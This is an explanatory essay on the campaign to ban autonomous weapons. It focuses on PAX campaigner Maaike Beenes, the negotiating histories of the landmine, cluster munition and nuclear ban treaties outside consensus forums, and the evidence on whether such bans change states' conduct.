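# Maaike Beenes and the case for banning killer robots on the model of earlier weapons treaties

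## Maaike Beenes's work and the argument from earlier weapons bans

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which they call killer robots, argue that governments should ban them by the method that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017. Each time, governments that wanted a ban stopped waiting for those that did not and wrote the treaty in a forum where no single state could block it.

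Maaike Beenes, a Dutch disarmament campaigner, worked on cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons in the late 2010s at PAX, a peace organisation in the Netherlands. *Divestment, impact investment and other actions by cities, universities and parliaments* (Basel Peace Office, 2019), the booklet of a Basel conference where she gave two talks, lists her as a programme officer for humanitarian disarmament at PAX in April 2019. By then she had taken part in the negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) for PAX and for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. She told the Basel audience that her background was in international relations and political science.

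Most of her reports from these years are about investment in weapons makers. With Susi Snyder she wrote the 2018 edition of *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, about the financial institutions that invest in makers of nuclear weapons, and in October 2019 she published *Beyond the bomb*, about institutions that restrict such investments. *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018) covers financial institutions that invest in makers of cluster bombs. In August 2019 PAX published *Don't be evil?*, a survey of technology companies that she co-wrote with Frank Slijper, the lead author. Slijper followed it that November with a study of arms manufacturers and thanked her in it.

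Beenes does not argue in any known text that the three earlier bans are a model for one on autonomous weapons. She came closest in her Basel talk, *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. She said PAX works from the principle that some weapons are inherently inhumane and that nobody should ever use them, and she listed nuclear weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons together as weapons PAX wants to prohibit or regulate. She added that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns inspired ICAN, which began in 2007. This connects the nuclear weapons ban to the two earlier bans, but other people extended the connection to autonomous weapons.

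### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) gives the Mini Harpy as an example of a weapon near the boundary of this definition. The Mini Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area. Its Israeli manufacturer advertises that it waits for a target to appear and then destroys the target within seconds.

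PAX defines the weapons slightly differently. Its page *Killer Robots* describes them as weapons that can select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, of the British group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", as the Future of Life Institute notes in a podcast on banning nuclear and autonomous weapons. It means that a person understands, decides on and can limit each use of force. A weapon can attack without further intervention and still be under such control. For example, the crew of a defensive gun that picks out incoming rockets by itself may control it well enough by limiting where, when and against what it fires. PAX therefore wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate the others, and "ban" in this debate is often shorthand for both.

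Humanitarian disarmament, the name of Beenes's programme, means making weapons law to prevent and remedy human suffering. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, extends this aim to environmental harm. It also identifies an inclusive process as a feature of the approach, along with provisions that ban future use and address past harm by helping victims and clearing land. Older arms control mostly tried to balance military power. The legal scholar Bonnie Docherty dates the change to the Mine Ban Treaty and describes the new approach as a move away from perceived national security interests and towards ending civilian suffering.

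The forum at the centre of the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva and add protocols on particular weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They customarily decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no participating state objects.

### *Don't be evil?*

PAX's survey *Don't be evil?* takes its title from Google's former official motto, as the Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* notes. The researchers chose fifty companies from twelve countries, all active in at least one of these fields: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous and swarming aircraft, and ground robots. They sent each company a short questionnaire about its activities and policies, and supplemented the answers with their own research.

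The ranking depended on whether a company developed technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had committed not to contribute to such weapons. Companies with a clear commitment were labelled "best practice". Those with relevant technology and military work but no commitment were labelled "high concern". According to PAX's summary, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, seven companies showed best practice, 22 were of medium concern and 21 were of high concern.

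PAX placed Google in its top class. In 2018 Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video images, and the company let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google told PAX that it had since formally reviewed more than a hundred projects. VisionLabs, a Russian pattern recognition company, said its contracts forbade military use and that it monitored its partners' final products. PAX rated Amazon and Microsoft as high concern; both were bidding at the time for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Anduril, Clarifai and Palantir worked on relevant technology and did not answer repeated requests to state a position.

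The DroneBullet, a case from the bottom class, shows why PAX cared about firms that did not think of themselves as making killer robots. It is a small Canadian interceptor, made by AerialX, that identifies, tracks and rams other drones by itself. In *Don't Be Evil*, a companion article in Clingendael Spectator, PAX staff argued that it could hunt other kinds of targets if given a different target library, and the manufacturer was already adapting it to carry a warhead.

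PAX asked companies to promise publicly that they would not contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, to write that promise into a policy, and to keep their employees informed and free to object. According to the *Spectator* article, a serious policy would include an ethics committee to assess every new project, an assessment of the possible uses of all the technology a company develops, and a clause forbidding use of the technology in such weapons, especially in contracts with defence ministries and arms producers.

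These findings date from 2019, and the method had limits. PAX chose the fifty companies for their relevance, so seven in fifty is not an estimate for the industry. The top grade also depended on a company's commitments, which are easier for outsiders to establish than its conduct. A company can drop a pledge it made alone, as Google did when it removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. PAX never offered corporate pledges as a replacement for law. Slijper, who put thirty of fifty arms manufacturers in the high-concern class and only four in the best, asked the manufacturers to act while states wrote binding rules.

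### The argument in four premises

The case for getting those rules by the route of the earlier bans comes from several hands. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A forum that works by consensus lets a few states block a ban.
2. Campaigners and like-minded states, meaning governments that already want a strong treaty, can negotiate one elsewhere.
3. Such a ban changes conduct even if the major military powers stay out.
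4. Autonomous weapons are similar enough to landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons for the method to work again.

Therefore states should negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the consensus forum.

Human Rights Watch (2022) presents the first premise as a finding about the CCW. It reported that most participating states favoured a binding instrument, that major military powers repeatedly used the consensus process to block their proposals, and that three meetings between December 2021 and July 2022 achieved little. The measures that do win consensus tend to be weak. An article on the law site Just Security quotes one agreed conclusion, that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, and observes that this amounts to calling unlawful use unlawful. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'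 Has Just Been Cleared* finds the same weakness in the CCW's older protocol on incendiary weapons, which protects civilian areas from firebombing but not soldiers. The CCW's record thus gives good support to the premise that consensus can produce law, but only law as strong as the most reluctant state will accept.

The same writers support the second premise with the three treaties. Human Rights Watch examined how each came about and advised supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to look for an alternative forum. Just Security singled out the cluster munitions process as the useful model. Beenes and Uiterwaal had also called that process a strong example of how a broad partnership of governments, international organisations and civil society could produce a convention that makes a difference to civilians. An alternative forum could still be within the United Nations, since states negotiated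 the TPNW under the General Assembly, where they can outvote a minority.

The argument depends most on the third premise. If it fails, the first two show only that willing states can bind themselves, and those are seldom the states whose weapons cause concern. Its defenders rely on norms, shared expectations about conduct that can influence governments which never accepted them as law, and on stigma, the damage to reputation that follows from making, using or financing a weapon that most people find unacceptable. Beenes and Uiterwaal claimed that the cluster munitions convention had such effects well beyond its membership: around 150 states condemned the use of the weapon in a yearly UN resolution, and many non-members kept to the rules in practice. Arms Control Association's *Stigmatizing Cluster Munitions* makes a similar claim, adding that non-members accused of using cluster munitions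 passionately deny it. A denial suggests that the state minds being accused, but doesn't show that it stopped using the weapon, and voting for a resolution is easier than giving up a weapon. Beenes and Uiterwaal also listed seven companies, in Brazil, China, India and South Korea, that still made cluster munitions.

Few of these writers defend the fourth premise at length, though they rely on it whenever they call an earlier treaty a model. Autonomous weapons would have to be similar enough to weapons already banned for willing states to agree on what they are banning, and for stigma to attach to the weapons once banned. A landmine is an object that an inspector can hold and count, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that one version of a drone may have and the next may lack. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, is more cautious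 for this sort of reason. It concludes that many lessons of earlier negotiations apply to new military technology, but that negotiators must adapt them. It recommends restrictions on behaviour and operational use within a wider set of rules, which differs considerably from applying the landmine treaty's approach to a new weapon.

PAX wants the treaty as well. Its Dutch policy brief *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* (2023) argued that a treaty guaranteeing meaningful human control was necessary, feasible and in the interest of Dutch national security. PAX's later *Machines should not decide on life and death* urged states to begin negotiations after more than ten years of discussion. Most of the support for the four premises therefore comes from people who already want the conclusion. PAX, Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada were all founding members of the Campaign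 to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has pressed for a ban since 2013. Their inside knowledge of the earlier negotiations makes them good sources on how a ban comes about, but they are less impartial about how much it achieves.

### Six lessons from the nuclear ban

The most complete short statement of the case is an essay that Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, wrote after 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on 7 July 2017. The group draws six lessons from that treaty for a ban on autonomous weapons, and says they reinforce what campaigners had learned from landmines and cluster munitions.

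One lesson concerns who gets to decide. The essay argues that for decades only the security worries of the five recognised nuclear powers seemed to count, a habit it calls colonial. In 2016, it recounts, a British ambassador told other delegations that the states pressing for a ban had no security concerns, while its opponents did. The remedy was to hold meetings that no participant could block and that were open to every state, international organisations and civil society. The group expects the same habit to return as an assumption that only "we" will have autonomous weapons and have better reasons for wanting them than others have for objecting.

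The essay draws two further lessons about how to argue. First, discussing a weapon's humanitarian, legal and moral side is useful even when others insist on "hard security", because it brings in states that have no arsenal but would suffer the consequences. Second, campaigners should not concede that their opponents are the rational ones. The essay argues that people who speak for state security also start from values, and that supporters of the nuclear ban had realistic security reasons too. These lessons explain how willing states form a coalition, but they leave open whether such arguments would persuade a military that has a use for the weapon.

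Governments should also listen to scientists. Scientists warned world leaders about nuclear weapons early on, but the warnings had no effect. More than 3,000 scientists later signed a letter supporting the 2017 negotiations. Thousands of AI researchers and roboticists have since called for a ban on autonomous weapons before the weapons come into use.

The essay supports the third premise, on norms, and cites the hostility of the United States, Britain and France as evidence. It argues that they would not object so strongly to a treaty that does not bind them unless they expected it to damage their standing as legitimate owners of nuclear weapons. The inference is reasonable, but it concerns only what those governments feared in 2017, and none of them gave up any warheads.

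The essay's first lesson is that prohibiting a weapon is much easier before anyone has used it. The TPNW came 71 years, 11 months and one day after Hiroshima. In that time nine more states built nuclear weapons, and the world's stock climbed above 60,000 before falling to about 15,000. These figures are strong evidence that delay is harmful, but weaker evidence that an early ban would have been easy. Nobody managed one in 1945, and states banned landmines and cluster munitions only after using them for decades.

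## How the three bans were negotiated without consensus

Campaigners first tried to ban landmines inside the CCW. In October 1992, when mines were killing or injuring an estimated 26,000 people a year, six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The international relations scholar Petrova writes in *Humanitarian Arms Control I* (2025) that campaigners convinced France to call for a conference to review the CCW and put a ban on its agenda. The conference opened in Vienna in 1995 and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996 without agreeing to a ban. CCW members did tighten the convention's protocol on mines, banning mines that detectors cannot find and requiring better records of minefields.

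The consensus rule explains only part of this failure. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, report that just over 40 states supported a total ban at the close of the conference, and about 50 did that October. This was roughly a quarter of the world's governments, so a ban might also have lost an open vote in 1996. But the consensus rule did stop these states from going ahead within the CCW. The UN's Conference on Disarmament was no better, since it also worked by consensus and was about to stagnate.

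### Landmines: the Ottawa process

As the Geneva conference closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of states that wanted a ban. They met in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty governments took part in full, which required endorsing a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations. Another 24, including Russia, India and Israel, came as observers. Human Rights Watch counts 75 "pro-ban" states at the Ottawa meeting, which seems to include the observers.

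In the closing session Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised the government delegates by inviting all states to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The ICBL, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) immediately backed the deadline.

Austria circulated a draft within weeks, and governments discussed successive versions in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. The Brussels meeting in June 1997 drew 156 states, 97 of which signed a declaration on the essentials of the treaty. Only states that supported this declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo that September. Other states attended as observers, along with the UN, the ICRC and the ICBL. Decisions would be made by a two-thirds majority if consensus proved impossible.

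At Oslo, the United States asked for three exceptions to the ban on antipersonnel mines. The first, meant for Korea, would have covered states serving under a UN command where a military armistice was in place. The other two would have covered mines that formed part of mixed weapons systems and mines that a foreign state kept on a member's territory. Maslen and Herby, who were both in the ICRC's delegation, recall that delegates discussed the Korean exception at great length, inside and outside the hall, before refusing it. Delegates also refused the other two. They considered letting any state defer its obligations for a fixed period, but dropped the idea when the United States found it insufficient. In a consensus forum, the United States could have held up the treaty until it got at least some of what it wanted.

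The states that stayed still made concessions to one another. The first Austrian draft gave governments one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear their minefields. By the end of the Oslo conference, the limits had grown to four years for stockpiles and ten for minefields, and badly affected countries could ask for extensions of up to ten years to clear their land. Anti-vehicle mines that explode when someone tampers with them stayed legal. Germany and others had wanted detailed verification, but Norway, Sweden and Switzerland argued that a humanitarian treaty didn't need it, and delegates settled for annual reports and the possibility of fact-finding missions.

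Campaigners, some of them landmine survivors, were present throughout. One American negotiator complained that they had almost the same status as governments and called the result "a free for all". The ICBL lobbied against the American proposals and won a clause on helping survivors return to social and economic life. It had also hoped the treaty would expressly bind rebel groups as well as states, but governments left that out.

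Delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, less than a year after Axworthy's speech, and never had to use the voting rule. In December, 121 governments signed it.

### Cluster munitions: the Oslo process

Norway repeated the method nine years later. The CCW's 2003 protocol on unexploded weapons set no specific rules for cluster munitions. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions widely in Lebanon, a group of states proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol on them. Several other states objected, and the proposal failed because the CCW decides by consensus. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own talks.

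At the first meeting, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration promising a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. Norway led the process with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. After further meetings in Lima and Vienna, states met in Wellington and endorsed a second declaration, which committed them to negotiate on the basis of a particular draft. Only states that endorsed it could negotiate at the last conference, in Dublin. Despite this condition, the process included more than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions and two-thirds of those that had made or used them, by Human Rights Watch's count.

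The Oslo group of lead states also kept control of the draft and revised it after each meeting, whereas UN negotiators often print every rival wording in brackets, including the weakest, and then argue over each one. Campaigners could speak in the plenary sessions and working groups, and survivors known as "ban advocates" did so too, but only states could formally propose wording or adopt the treaty. On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted it by acclamation.

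The two-thirds rule applied in Dublin too, and again nobody called a vote. Just Security reasonably argues that the option still mattered, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise. No government had a veto in the landmine and cluster munition talks, but states still largely worked by consensus.

### Nuclear weapons: a mandate from the General Assembly

The stalled forum for nuclear weapons was the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges its members to pursue disarmament. Its review conferences, held every five years, also work by consensus. At the 2010 conference, states without nuclear weapons voiced concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of these weapons. Norway then hosted a conference on those consequences in March 2013, followed by Mexico in early 2014 and Austria in December 2014.

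The early meetings attracted a wide range of states. Dall (2017), in *A Balancing Act*, counts 19 of NATO's 25 non-nuclear members at all three conferences. Many began to withdraw once speakers at the conference in Mexico cited the landmine ban as a precedent. Germany told the meeting that the comparison was unconvincing and would antagonise the countries whose cooperation disarmament needed. Austria ended the last conference with a pledge to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, and 127 states backed its call to fill the legal gap.

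States then failed to agree on a final document at the 2015 NPT review. In the UN General Assembly, 138 states voted to set up a working group, which met in Geneva in 2016 and recommended negotiations on a ban. On 27 October 2016 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a negotiating conference by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed the mandate in December. Shirobokova (2017), in *Europe and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that Switzerland had asked the resolution's sponsors to mention the importance of general agreement, or at least of consensus, and abstained after they refused.

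The negotiations opened in New York in March 2017, and any UN member could take part without first committing to anything. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. Delegates from 132 states attended the opening week and returned for three weeks in June and July. On 7 July they adopted the TPNW by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The rules for all three treaties allowed a vote, but only this one needed it.

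Campaigners had less access than in the earlier talks. ICAN and its partners had helped shape the humanitarian conferences, and in New York they and survivors of nuclear weapons spoke in open sessions. But delegates settled the final text in closed sessions that excluded both the campaigners and the ICRC.

### Two routes around a veto

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
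| **Forum left** | CCW | CCW | NPT review conferences |
| **Lead states** | Canada, with Austria, Norway, South Africa and others | Norway, with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa |
| **Launch to adoption** | October 1996 to September 1997 | February 2007 to May 2008 | December 2016 to July 2017 |
| **Decision rule** | Two-thirds majority, never used | Two-thirds majority, never used | Two-thirds majority, used |
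| **States adopting** | No vote; 121 signed in December 1997 | 107 | 122 |

The nuclear talks look the quickest of the three because their preparatory work came before the mandate. They took more than four years, counting from the first humanitarian conference.

Willing states negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties in stand-alone processes that they organised and hosted themselves. The TPNW was negotiated at a conference that the UN General Assembly set up by majority vote. The organisers of a stand-alone process can require states to make a commitment before they join, and can give campaigners close access to the negotiations. A General Assembly conference has UN authority from the start, but it has to admit sceptical states, and its rules give campaigners less access.

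The two routes also differed in how much the coalition grew. About 50 governments supported a landmine ban in October 1996, and 121 signed one fourteen months later. The cluster munitions process grew from 46 states to 107. The nuclear talks began with 123 votes and ended with 122. These numbers measure slightly different things, but they suggest that the stand-alone processes recruited many of their supporters along the way, whereas the General Assembly turned an existing majority into a treaty.

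Some governments worry that a treaty made outside the UN carries less weight. Human Rights Watch replies that UN agencies took part in the stand-alone processes that produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and that the Secretary-General is the official depositary of both. It also compares memberships. In late 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 parties, the CCW 126 and the cluster munitions treaty 110, so only the landmine treaty had more parties than the CCW, the forum that both treaties' founders had left.

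Voting is also an older practice than consensus. *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford 1999) compares the landmine ban with the 1899 agreements against expanding bullets and poison gas, which states also negotiated by majority vote and without the support of many major powers. Petrova traces the CCW's consensus rule to Cold War arms control, which depended on deals between the superpowers. Maslen and Herby call the Ottawa process a return to the traditional way of making the laws of war.

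All this supports the claim that willing states can get around a veto. It is weaker evidence that voting itself speeds up negotiations. The organisers of the two stand-alone processes screened participants, and the main opponents of a nuclear ban chose not to take part. Delegates who already agree on a treaty's purpose will probably finish it quickly under almost any decision-making rule.

### How the Netherlands came to vote no

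The Netherlands was the exception, because it took part in the New York talks on a nuclear ban without having accepted their purpose. It had belonged to the core group behind the landmine treaty, but it is also a member of NATO and hosts American nuclear weapons. Its path to the talks began in April 2015, when the lower house of parliament adopted a motion by Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, of the liberal party D66. The motion told the government to take a substantive part in any international negotiations on a nuclear ban, without prejudging the result.

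PAX, the Dutch Red Cross and ASN Bank ran a petition for a national ban on nuclear weapons. It gathered more than 45,000 signatures, enough to put the proposal before parliament, which debated it on 28 April 2016. Parliament did not adopt a national ban, but a large majority supported working towards an international one, and PAX reported that Bert Koenders, the foreign minister, agreed to pursue it at the UN working group. One of the motions from that debate, listed by PAX (2021), also asked the government to encourage its NATO allies to join the negotiations. In PAX's *The Netherlands should actively negotiate an international nuclear weapons ban treaty* (2016), PAX campaigner Krista van Velzen credited the petition with putting nuclear disarmament high on the political agenda.

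The government did less than parliament had asked and did not support the working group's recommendation to start negotiations. In written questions that Koenders (2016) answered on 27 October, members of parliament asked whether the minister understood that a majority had expected a vote in favour. That same day the Netherlands abstained in the UN committee. Ten days earlier the United States had sent its allies a letter strongly encouraging them to vote no, and every other NATO member that voted did so. The Dutch government's *Stemverklaring van Nederland bij de Verenigde Naties* (2016) states that the Netherlands supported a ban in principle, but only one that was verifiable and comprehensive, did not detract from the NPT and had the support of nuclear-armed states. The last condition restored the nuclear powers' veto, which the new process had removed. Jan Gruiters, the head of PAX, complained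 to DutchNews.nl (2016) that the government had once again ignored parliament.

In March 2017 the Netherlands was the only NATO country to join the talks in New York on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. PAX (2017) welcomed this and urged the government to find a way to endorse the treaty, though it conceded that this would be a challenge. Beenes was among the campaigners at the talks, and a delegation of Dutch MPs observed them for a week in June.

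The main obstacle was NATO. The draft banned stationing nuclear weapons on a member's territory and any assistance with their use, and NATO's defence plans involve both. The Dutch delegation proposed a "temporality clause" that would have let states postpone these prohibitions as long as they kept to their rights and duties under the NPT. Koenders later argued, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nucleaire ontwapening en non-proliferatie* (2017), that the clause could have made the ban acceptable to the recognised nuclear powers and their allies. Most delegations rejected it because they thought temporarily exempting those states, the only ones with weapons to give up or host, would have defeated the ban's purpose.

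The Netherlands then voted against the text. In its statement to the conference, the Dutch government said that the treaty conflicted with NATO obligations, that compliance could not be verified, and that the treaty took precedence over the NPT. It also thanked the campaigners in the room for their work. Koenders told parliament that a vote against would make the Dutch position clear to both sides, whereas another abstention would not. The government still held that position in October 2023, when the foreign ministry told ICAN that the country could not join the treaty in its current form, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

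Dutch civil society thus got the government to attend the talks and explain its reasons publicly, but not to change its policy on NATO. The petition was not the only reason the government attended. When Koenders explained why the Netherlands had taken part, he cited Sjoerdsma's motion, which parliament had adopted a year before it debated the petition. But the petition and the motions that followed it probably made it harder for the government to stay away.

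The episode also tests the argument about consensus, because PAX had worked to bring the Netherlands into the negotiations and it was the only government to vote no. Under the CCW's consensus rule, that single vote would have blocked the treaty. Under the rules of the landmine talks, the Netherlands would have had to endorse the ban beforehand or attend as an observer. For the Dutch to take part fully without being able to block the treaty, the forum had to admit sceptics and be able to outvote them.

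### Campaigners, lead states and the end of the Cold War

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that campaigners made much difference. Petrova herself notes that the end of the Cold War mattered, because security threats to both blocs had receded. This left room for human rights and development on the international agenda, and smaller states no longer had to follow the great powers so closely. Governments also did things that campaigners could not. Only a foreign minister could have issued Axworthy's invitation, and Maslen and Herby give much of the credit for the Oslo text to the conference chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa.

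The nuclear talks give this objection more support. Austria, which led them, is neutral, outside any nuclear alliance, and has opposed nuclear weapons for decades. Norway had a stronger record of leading humanitarian bans and an active disarmament movement, and it hosted the first of the humanitarian conferences. But it drew back after a Conservative-led government took office in October 2013 and the discussion turned towards a ban, and in 2016 it voted against the negotiations. Alliance membership predicted European governments' positions in these talks much better than the strength of their campaigners did.

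Petrova replies that campaigners drove the landmine ban, even if conditions at the time were favourable. Aid workers and surgeons in Cambodia, Angola and elsewhere gathered the evidence on casualties, which made them the experts. They then shifted the burden of proof, so that governments had to show that mines were indispensable and not merely useful. Rutherford adds that the ICBL's members used new communications technology to settle disputes among themselves before taking a common position to their governments.

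The order of events favours this account for landmines. The ICBL began in 1992, the ICRC called for a ban in 1994, Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, and Canada called its meeting only in 1996. The end of the Cold War helps to explain why a weapons ban was possible in the 1990s, but not why governments chose landmines, which were cheap and had been used by armies for decades without much controversy. A treaty also does not require improving relations between the great powers, since 122 states adopted the TPNW while Koenders was warning parliament of rising tension and nuclear rhetoric. Improving relations may, however, have been necessary to bring in the great powers' allies. Germany, Norway and the Netherlands all helped to lead the landmine process, but twenty years later none of them voted for the nuclear ban.

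## Whether a ban works when major military powers stay out

The United States, Russia, China and India have joined none of the three treaties. The third premise is that a ban changes conduct even without them. It could affect states that join, states that don't, and companies that make the weapons or finance their makers. Each group needs a separate test, because a treaty could greatly change its members' conduct without affecting anyone else's.

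The landmine treaty has 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) counts 112 in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, plus 12 states that have signed but not ratified. The TPNW is smaller, with 75 members and 25 further signatories in September 2026, according to Kawasaki's *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) put the total at 101 by December. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection.

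Most other figures come from two yearly reports, the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor. Campaigners publish both but cover bad news at length. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) has the latest available numbers on mine stockpiles and production. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) summarise the 2026 editions.

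| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 162 | 112 |
| **Stocks destroyed by members** | Over 55 million mines, in 94 states | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions, in 42 states |
| **Non-members listed as producers** | 12 | 18 |
| **Governments reported to have used them recently** | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
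| **People killed or injured in 2025** | 6,929, including by other unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |

### States that join

Treaty membership alone is weak evidence that a ban works, because governments find it easiest to ban weapons they don't want. It would be better evidence if a government gave up weapons it had, or didn't use them when it had a military reason to.

Almost all members of the two conventional treaties have finished destroying their declared stockpiles. No member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions has any left to destroy. Six keep a few munitions for research and training, which the convention allows, and Germany has the most, with 50. Among members of the Mine Ban Treaty, only Greece and Ukraine still had stockpiles to destroy in late 2025, more than fifteen years after their deadlines. Some of this ammunition was probably old, and armies would have scrapped part of it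 anyway, but that is less likely to explain why nearly a hundred states destroyed everything they had declared.

Finland is a useful case because its government evidently still saw a use for mines. It kept a little over 12,000 for training and research while it was in the treaty, and now that it has left, it plans to acquire a million. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, criticises the plan for the risk to civilians. Finland's need to acquire so many suggests that the treaty kept its arsenal far below what its government would have chosen.

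Members of the cluster munitions treaty have a better record of not using the weapon than members of the landmine treaty. No member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008, though the Monitor could not establish who used them in northern Mali, a member state, in May 2026. By contrast, Landmine Monitor found growing signs in 2024 and 2025 that Ukraine, a member of the landmine treaty, was using antipersonnel mines. Ukraine is still investigating reports that its forces used them around Izium in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying mines along their border in 2025, which Cambodia denied.

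Few treaty members have fought a major war against an invading army, so their restraint has seldom been seriously tested. Ukraine has fought one, and its conduct suggests that membership alone does not hold back a government fighting for survival.

The treaties also oblige members to clear contaminated land. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty released about 1,115 square kilometres in 2024 and destroyed at least 105,640 mines in the process. They released four-fifths of that land through non-technical survey, in which teams rule out mines by checking records and questioning local people, without digging. Members of the cluster munitions convention released another 114 square kilometres in 2025, but only one of them, Bosnia and Herzegovina, finished clearing its cluster munitions between 2021 and 2026.

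Mine clearance can continue without the major powers joining the treaty, but it has relied on their money. The United States was among the three largest donors to mine action in 2024. When it froze foreign aid in February 2025, clearance teams in Southeast Asia and elsewhere had to pause their work. The United States later ended grants that had paid for clearance in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan.

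The TPNW cannot pass the same test, since no member had nuclear weapons to give up when it joined. Its members can, however, look after victims. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund to pay for this help, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports.

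### States that stay out

A ban influences countries that have not joined it if they stop making, selling or using a weapon they would otherwise have wanted. But a government may also stop because it is at peace, has found something better, or had already decided to before the treaty existed. The American moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines, for example, dates from 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, so the treaty may have helped to keep it going but did not start it. The moratorium appeared to end in late 2024, when the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine.

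The same problem is worse for nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, but that restraint began long before the TPNW. The TPNW also did not stop the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia from expiring in February 2026.

Production figures give the argument some support. Landmine Monitor lists 12 countries outside the treaty as mine producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines. It includes the other eight because they have not ruled out production. The decline to four active countries outside the treaty suggests that the industry is in disrepute, though weak demand would also explain it. More countries appear to be making cluster munitions, with evidence of new production in nine.

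The Convention on Cluster Munitions has some support among states that have not joined it. In December 2025, 138 states, 25 of them non-members, voted for the yearly United Nations resolution in favour of the convention. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, and the United States had never opposed the resolution before.

The evidence that the treaties change how non-members fight is poor. Every government the Monitor identified as using cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026 was outside the treaty banning them. Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that Myanmar's armed forces have laid antipersonnel mines every year since the first edition in 1999. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine.

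Recent transfers count against the view that the stigma affects even non-members. The United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a shipment of almost 50,000 American-made munitions from Türkiye, which would involve companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria, which is a member of the convention. Governments worried about their reputation would probably have been more discreet, although American law requires the notification to Congress, and helping an invaded country is easier to defend than most uses of the weapon.

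Casualty figures are difficult to interpret as a measure of a ban's success. Mine casualties are far below their early 1990s level, but that earlier level is an estimate, and today's figures include only the cases that the Monitor could record. Casualties have also risen recently. The 2025 total was 10 percent higher than the year before, and casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024.

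Neither trend is a good measure of the treaty's effect. Myanmar, which has never joined, had the most casualties in 2025, with 1,891. Syria came second, with 1,602, and many of its victims were civilians returning home to land that was already mined when the Assad government fell. Improvised mines caused more casualties than any other type of mine in 2024, and they come mostly from armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states.

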